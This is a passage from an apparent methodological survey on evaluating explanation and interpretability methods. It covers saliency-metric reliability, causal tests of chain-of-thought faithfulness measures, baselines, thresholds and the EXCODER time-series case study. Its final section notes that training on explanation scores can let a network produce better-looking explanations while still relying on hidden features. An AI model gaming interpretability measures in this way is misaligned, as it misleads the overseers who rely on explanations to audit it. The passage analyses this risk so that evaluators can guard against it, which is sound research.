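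The measures also disagreed with one another. The edge detector ranked low when the most important pixels were replaced first, but highest when the least important were replaced first. It ranked highest there because it gives little importance to flat areas of color, and replacing those with an average color removes little information. Switching from average to random replacement colors also changed the order of the methods, and the two versions of one measure correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

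These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such measures can be unreliable. A low alpha may also reflect real differences between images. If one method is better on frogs and another on ships, even a perfect measure would rank them differently from photograph to photograph. A high alpha doesn't show that a measure is valid, since one that ranked methods alphabetically would score 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the tests, treats reliability as necessary for validity. That is reasonable for repeated measurements of the same map, but requiring the same ranking of methods across different images is stricter.

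*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests measures by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. Mild noise leaves the prediction unchanged, so a measure's scores should hardly change. Disruptive noise changes the prediction, so the scores should get worse. For each kind of noise, the test gives one number for the distribution of scores and one for how they rank, and the overall result is the average of all four. On the ImageNet photographs, ten measures had averages between 0.48 and 0.70, and the lowest and highest were both measures of faithfulness.

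The average can hide a failure on one part of the test. Max-Sensitivity, a continuity measure, scored 0.60 in one version, the average of 0.45, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.02. The last figure means that disruptive noise made its score worse in only about 2% of comparisons. Whether this counts against the measure is debatable, because a method can be just as stable, and just as correct, on a scrambled network as on a trained one. Another of the four parts is an average p-value, which would be around 0.5 if mild noise had no systematic effect, so even an ideal measure would rarely score close to 1 overall. Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable measure may not be valid.

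### Testing a measure on known cases

A more direct test uses pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made such pairs by altering the facts that a language model works from. For example, one copy of the model might treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another might treat London as the capital. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. For the first copy, "because Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation and "because London is the capital" is not, so a good measure should score the Berlin explanation higher.

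One study tested seven measures on four tasks and two models, and counted how often each measure gave the faithful explanation the better score. Only one, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded, scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, and only five of those results were significantly better than chance. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other.

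Some measures scored almost 0, far below what guessing would score, because they only pass or fail each explanation. The two explanations in a pair therefore often tie, and a tie counts as a failure for the measure. Graded versions of other measures scored much higher than their pass-or-fail versions, in one case 0.824 compared with 0.008.

The design works only if the alteration succeeded. On an analogy task, the model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one more than half the time, so a low score there may not reflect a flaw in the measure. The study also concerns explanations of answers, not of activations. For learned representations, the nearest equivalents are neurons with a known function, which Oikarinen and colleagues used, and models trained on template data whose content is known.

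Human judgments can also serve as the standard, but people cannot observe a network's reasoning, so their labels of faithfulness are weaker evidence. The labels need checking too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a benchmark whose documentation and data disagreed about what its four label codes meant. The researchers resolved this partly by finding which interpretation reproduced the models' published accuracy.

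Sun concludes that the field should spend less effort looking for one universal faithfulness score and more establishing what each measure captures and where it fails. Someone running an evaluation now can do this on a small scale by testing each measure on a few explanations with deliberate errors and dropping any measure that doesn't detect them.

### An order of work

Once the measures have passed such a trial, the evaluation itself can proceed in six steps.

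1. State the claim. Specify the unit or activation, the kind of input, the intended readers, and whether the explanation concerns what activates the unit, what it encodes or what it does.
2. Choose one reading of each criterion, such as variance explained for completeness, and write it down with its measure before seeing any results.
3. Choose the baselines.
4. Run the checks that take little work and can rule a method out. Explain the same activation twice, shuffle the explanations among activations, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.
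5. Put the surviving methods through the costlier tests, such as interventions on the network, an independent reconstructor and predictions by readers.
6. Report a result for each criterion, with its baseline and an interval.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the first two steps as choosing a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a way to measure errors. Researchers do not need to write these down as formulas, but they should be able to state them if asked. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them.

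Each baseline guards against a different mistake.

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline scores as well |
|---|---|
| Explanations shuffled among activations | The score does not depend on which activation an explanation describes |
| One constant explanation | The measure rewards claims that are true of almost everything |
| Random explanations of the same size | Almost any explanation of that size would do |
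| A network with random weights | The result may come from the input or the architecture, not from learning |
| Randomly rotated activations | The result does not single out particular neurons |

A rotation mixes the neurons but keeps every distance and angle between activations. A retrained linear probe can undo the rotation, so rotating is a useful baseline for claims about individual neurons but not for claims about what a layer encodes.

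Most of these baselines take little computation. Shuffling reuses the existing explanations, and a rotation takes at most one extra pass through the network. The number of repetitions can also be small. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled versions score at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual limit of 0.05, so 20 shuffles are enough for one overall comparison. An evaluator who tests 100 features separately should expect about five false positives at that limit. The simplest correction lowers the limit to 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles per feature.

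Confidence intervals have to account for results that are not independent. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* had about 3.8 pieces of reasoning per question, so it recalculated its estimates by resampling whole questions. One estimate of 0.679 had an interval of 0.633 to 0.726, almost the same as without grouping by question. The difference can be much larger for free-text explanations, where one text contains many claims.

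### Two methods and a misleading average

Suppose two methods each describe 100 activations, with ten claims per description. The evaluator measures correctness as the share of claims that hold up when checked, and completeness as the variance that a reconstructor recovers from the text. For continuity, the evaluator divides the difference between explanations of close activations by the difference between explanations of unrelated ones, as before, and subtracts the result from one. Readability is the share of readers' predictions that match the writer's intended meaning. The third column gives the results for a constant text, "The passage is in English and continues after this point." The figures are invented.

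| Criterion | Method A | Method B | Constant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Completeness | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Continuity | 0.70 | 0.90 | Undefined |
| Readability | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 | Undefined |
| Correctness after shuffling | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Method B has the better average, but most of its claims are false. Its descriptions are hardly more accurate than descriptions written for other activations. It can still score well on completeness if its errors are regular enough for the reconstructor to decode. B also has the higher geometric mean, 0.71 to 0.70, even though a geometric mean penalizes low scores more heavily.

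The interval confirms the problem. If B's 1,000 claims were independent, the 95% interval for its correctness would be 0.37 to 0.43. Claims in the same text tend to be right or wrong together, however. With $m$ claims per text and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For ten claims and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the interval widens to 0.35–0.45. The shuffled score of 0.38 lies well inside it. A's interval is 0.76–0.84, far above its shuffled score of 0.35.

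The constant text shows why the baseline matters even when correctness is high. Its claims are nearly always true, but every activation gets the same text, so shuffling changes nothing. An evaluator who measured continuity only on close pairs would give this text a continuity score of 1 and an average score of 0.74, which is higher than A's.

### Averages, thresholds and profiles

Averaging scores across criteria makes sense only when a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. For example, someone tuning an already accurate method might accept slightly less completeness for much better readability, and a weighted average makes it easy to compare 50 settings. The weights should be based on the intended use, which Shanklin and colleagues think should also justify how evaluators aggregate results within a single measure.

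In a safety audit, readability can't make up for a false claim, so each measure needs a minimum threshold. If the evaluator requires at least 0.7 for correctness and 0.5 for the other three measures, A passes, B fails on correctness and the constant text fails on completeness. The lower end of each score's interval should meet the threshold, not just the estimate.

The 90% pass mark that Oikarinen and colleagues set for measures of label fit is a threshold of this kind. One measure, WPMI, averaged 89% across their four checks, nearly enough to pass, but got only 59% on one of them. Their results also show a weakness of thresholds, because another measure, inverse AUPRC, averaged 96% but fell just below the limit on one check, with 89.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues sensibly called both 89.5% and 90.5% inconclusive instead of treating them as different in kind. Adding thresholds also rejects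 more good methods by chance. A method with a 95% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only an 81% chance of passing them all.

A profile reports the four results separately. This suits published research, because researchers do not know what readers will use the method for. One reader may want ideas for experiments and tolerate some false claims, while another may need claims that are safe to act on. Nauta and colleagues favor this kind of multi-dimensional view. However, a profile does not rank methods overall, so someone who must choose one still has to add thresholds or weights.

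### EXCODER: several criteria in one evaluation

*EXCODER* reports such a profile for time-series classifiers. Its data cover weld quality, vibrations of CNC cutting machines and heartbeat recordings (ECG). Some classifiers receive the raw signal, while others receive a sequence of discrete codes, each standing for 25 time steps. The researchers applied up to five explanation methods to each classifier and evaluated the explanations in four ways.

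The first is a deletion test with a random baseline:

$$\text{score} = \text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Each AUC summarizes how well the classifier performs as more of the input is deleted, so a positive score means that deleting the parts identified by the explanation hurts performance more than random deletion does. For codes, the researchers trained the classifiers with an "unknown" code that could replace deleted ones, which partly avoids unnatural inputs.

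The second test trains each model with five different seeds and compares the explanations, and the third compares explanations from different methods for the same model. The fourth, similar subsequence accuracy, uses the short run of codes that an explanation ranks highest. Among the training examples with the same run at the same position, it measures the share that have the same class as the explained example. If 40 recordings match and 36 have the same class, the accuracy is 90%.

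| Data | Best deletion score: codes | Raw signal | Highest agreement between methods: codes | Raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| ECG | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Welding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Explanation methods agreed with each other more on codes than on raw signals, but raw signals gave the best deletion scores on two of the three datasets. No method scored best on the deletion test in every case. LIME was the most consistent across seeds and had the best subsequence accuracy.

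Explanation methods can agree without being correct. For one raw-signal classifier on the CNC data, four methods agreed at 0.84, yet their deletion scores were all about zero. This is probably because 96% of the CNC examples belong to one class and the classifier chose that class whatever the input, so deletion couldn't change its answer. Always choosing that class would give an F1 score of 0.49, averaged over both classes, and the classifier also scored 0.49 under random deletion. Checking the classifier's performance first would have revealed this problem.

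Subsequence accuracy compares the highlighted codes with the true classes in the training data, not with what the classifier uses. An explanation could therefore score well by highlighting a pattern typical of good welds, even if the classifier ignored that pattern. This is a limitation because *EXCODER* presents subsequence accuracy as partly a measure of correctness.

*EXCODER* lists randomizing the model and slightly changing the data among the available tests, but reports results for neither, so continuity in the sense used here remains untested. It describes code-based explanations as more compact and interpretable, but its evaluation included no readers, and the researchers call for work with domain experts.

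### When a measure becomes a training target

Nauta and colleagues see the most promise in using measures of explanation quality in training as well as evaluation, so that developers optimize a model for accuracy and explainability together. This could produce real improvements. For instance, a network trained to rely on fewer inputs can have a short explanation that is also true.

The risk is that only the score improves. Suppose a developer trains an explanation method to maximize

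$$Q = \text{completeness} + \lambda \times \text{stability}$$

where stability is the share of claims that stay the same between close activations. An informative method might have a completeness of 0.6 and a stability of 0.9, while a constant text has 0 and 1. Once $\lambda$ is greater than 6, the constant text wins.

If training changes only the explanations and leaves the network fixed, a rising score may come from text that suits the measure better, as with the descriptions trained for reconstruction in the previous section. If training can also change the network, the network may come to fit its explanations, but it may also learn to produce better-looking ones. For example, rewarding maps that highlight the dog might move the dog recognizer's map onto the dog while the network still relies on the grass. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning by Gilpin and colleagues that it is unethical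 to optimize explanations to hide undesirable attributes.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether improving a model on one faithfulness measure also improves it on others. They had each of three language models write several chains of reasoning per question, scored the chains on one measure, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. Then they scored the trained model on the other measures.

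Four of the measures test how altering the written reasoning affects the answer. Training on one of these improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. Training on a measure that instead removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights improved scores on measures of the written reasoning more often, in 47 of 55 cases. The gains were mostly small, averaging 0.02 or less.

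Two of the measures seemed to conflict. One inserts a mistake into the reasoning and gives a better score if the model's answer changes, while the other rewords the reasoning and gives a better score if the answer stays the same. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the score for inserted mistakes rose from 0.10 to 0.19, which would look like a clear success on its own, but the rewording score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from the ideal of 0.

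Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is valid, so a gain on all of them would not prove that the reasoning had become more faithful. Their design is still a good safeguard for developers who follow Nauta and colleagues' proposal. They can keep at least one measure of each criterion out of training, preferably one that works differently from the training measure, and compare its scores before and after training.

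Choosing settings is a mild form of training, so the same precaution applies. If 50 settings are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.045 better than it is. Measuring that setting again on new data removes this overestimate.
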